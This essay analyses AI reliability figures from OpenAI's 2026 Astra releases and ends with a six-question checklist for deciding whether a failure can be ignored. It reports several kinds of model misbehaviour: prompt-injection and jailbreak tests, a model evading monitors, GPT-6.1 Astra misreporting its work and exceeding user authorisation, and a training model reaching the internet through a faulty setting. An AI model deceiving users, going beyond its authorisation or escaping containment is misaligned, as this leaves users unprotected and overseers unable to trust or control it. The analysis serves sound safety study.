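OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent, which means the share that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. At the new rate, the probability that at least one of 1,000 independent attacks succeeds is still 0.88. The rate also depends on which attacks OpenAI chose, and real attackers may find better or worse ones.

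In another test, attackers try to talk the model into giving harmful help over several turns. OpenAI allows the attacker $n$ attempts and counts the model as successful only if all of them fail. This measures resistance to a persistent attacker better than an average over attempts does. It is still a threshold, because it covers only the attackers in the test and a limited number of attempts.

OpenAI also ran Astra on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This ratio is of little use to an operator with a risk budget, who needs the rate itself. Even if there were no failures in 54,000 independent tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 18,000. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed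 failures does not establish reliability across settings.

OpenAI also released Astra despite knowing that its written reasoning was less useful for catching misbehaviour than its predecessor's, and that it sometimes evaded monitors when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI noted that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had asked for evasion, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often overall. That argument is reasonable unless Astra is working against its monitors, in which case its low rate of detected violations would be weaker evidence, because some violations might have escaped detection.

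On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model did not always tell users truthfully what it had done, and it went beyond what they had authorised. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original press report did not name. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strict OpenAI's standard was or how far the model fell short of it.

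The designer of an office agent could face a similar trade-off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, though OpenAI had yet to investigate what caused its failures. An agent that works round obstacles will finish more tasks, but some of those obstacles are limits the user wanted it to respect. Jain called the balance difficult. A shield around the agent's tools could enforce such limits on every run, but only those that somebody had written as rules.

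On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This would ideally be a full safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the guidelines. Developers should attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and penalise models that exploit flaws in their tests. An alarm should automatically pause a suspicious run. The guidelines cover training but not deployment.

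*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi, discusses how much harm from such training is acceptable. It quotes Sean Heelan's view that a laboratory should guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems, and that any difficulty in doing so is the laboratory's problem. Zvi replies that some expected damage is acceptable if OpenAI pays for it and could afford the worst of it, but perhaps not if the damage has no limit. This reasoning from expected loss, with a limit, seems better than Heelan's worst-case standard for small harms that can be compensated, and the two nearly agree on unlimited harms. Zvi also wants developers to count attempted violations as incidents even when a safeguard stops them. This would help with estimation too, because attempts are more common than successes and so easier to measure.

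OpenAI had meanwhile found a gap in its containment. On 20 September, a model in training used a faulty setting in the system that looks up internet addresses to get limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

By November OpenAI was using different criteria at different stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that frontier models should train without live internet access, behind several layers of isolation, because the company cannot yet rely on their alignment. This isolation is meant to make contact with the outside world impossible, which is a sure requirement. A deployed agent often needs the internet to do its work, so after release OpenAI depends more on alignment and monitoring, which only reduce the probability of harm. This is a sensible division. The September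 gap shows why OpenAI doesn't rely on isolation alone.

The company has since proposed that others meet a similar standard. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), its leaders want developers to prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents.

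### A checklist

Before deciding to ignore a failure, a designer should be able to answer six questions.

1. Where does the randomness come from? A proof of probability one assumes random draws with certain properties. The designer should check that the generator has them, that separate processes have separate seeds, and that a retry doesn't reuse the old draws.

2. Is there an opponent? If someone can predict the draws or choose the inputs, an average failure rate is the wrong figure. The designer needs the failure rate under the opponent's best strategy, or a shield that works whatever the opponent does.

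3. How many runs will there be? A null failure stays null over any number of runs. For any other failure, the designer should compare the risk of the whole deployment with the budget, and ask whether many other operators are taking the same risk.

4. Would the failures come together? Ten thousand copies of one model share its weaknesses, so one message may defeat them all. Failures that arrive together may be rarer than independent ones, but they can overwhelm a company that could easily have repaired them one at a time.

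5. Can anyone undo the damage? An operator can learn from reversible failures and lower their rate over time. After an irreversible one, there may be no second chance. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives priority to severe risks whose harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", which are the ones that leave no time or no means for repair.

6. How far can the designer trust the mathematical model? Suppose a calculation gives a failure probability of $10^{-9}$, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the calculation is wrong and the true probability is 1/100. The overall probability is then about $10^{-5}$, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. Making the calculated figure smaller would not help. The same holds for a calculated probability of zero, so the designer should spend any further effort on looking for what the model leaves out, such as a second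 way to delete a file or an overlooked route to the internet.
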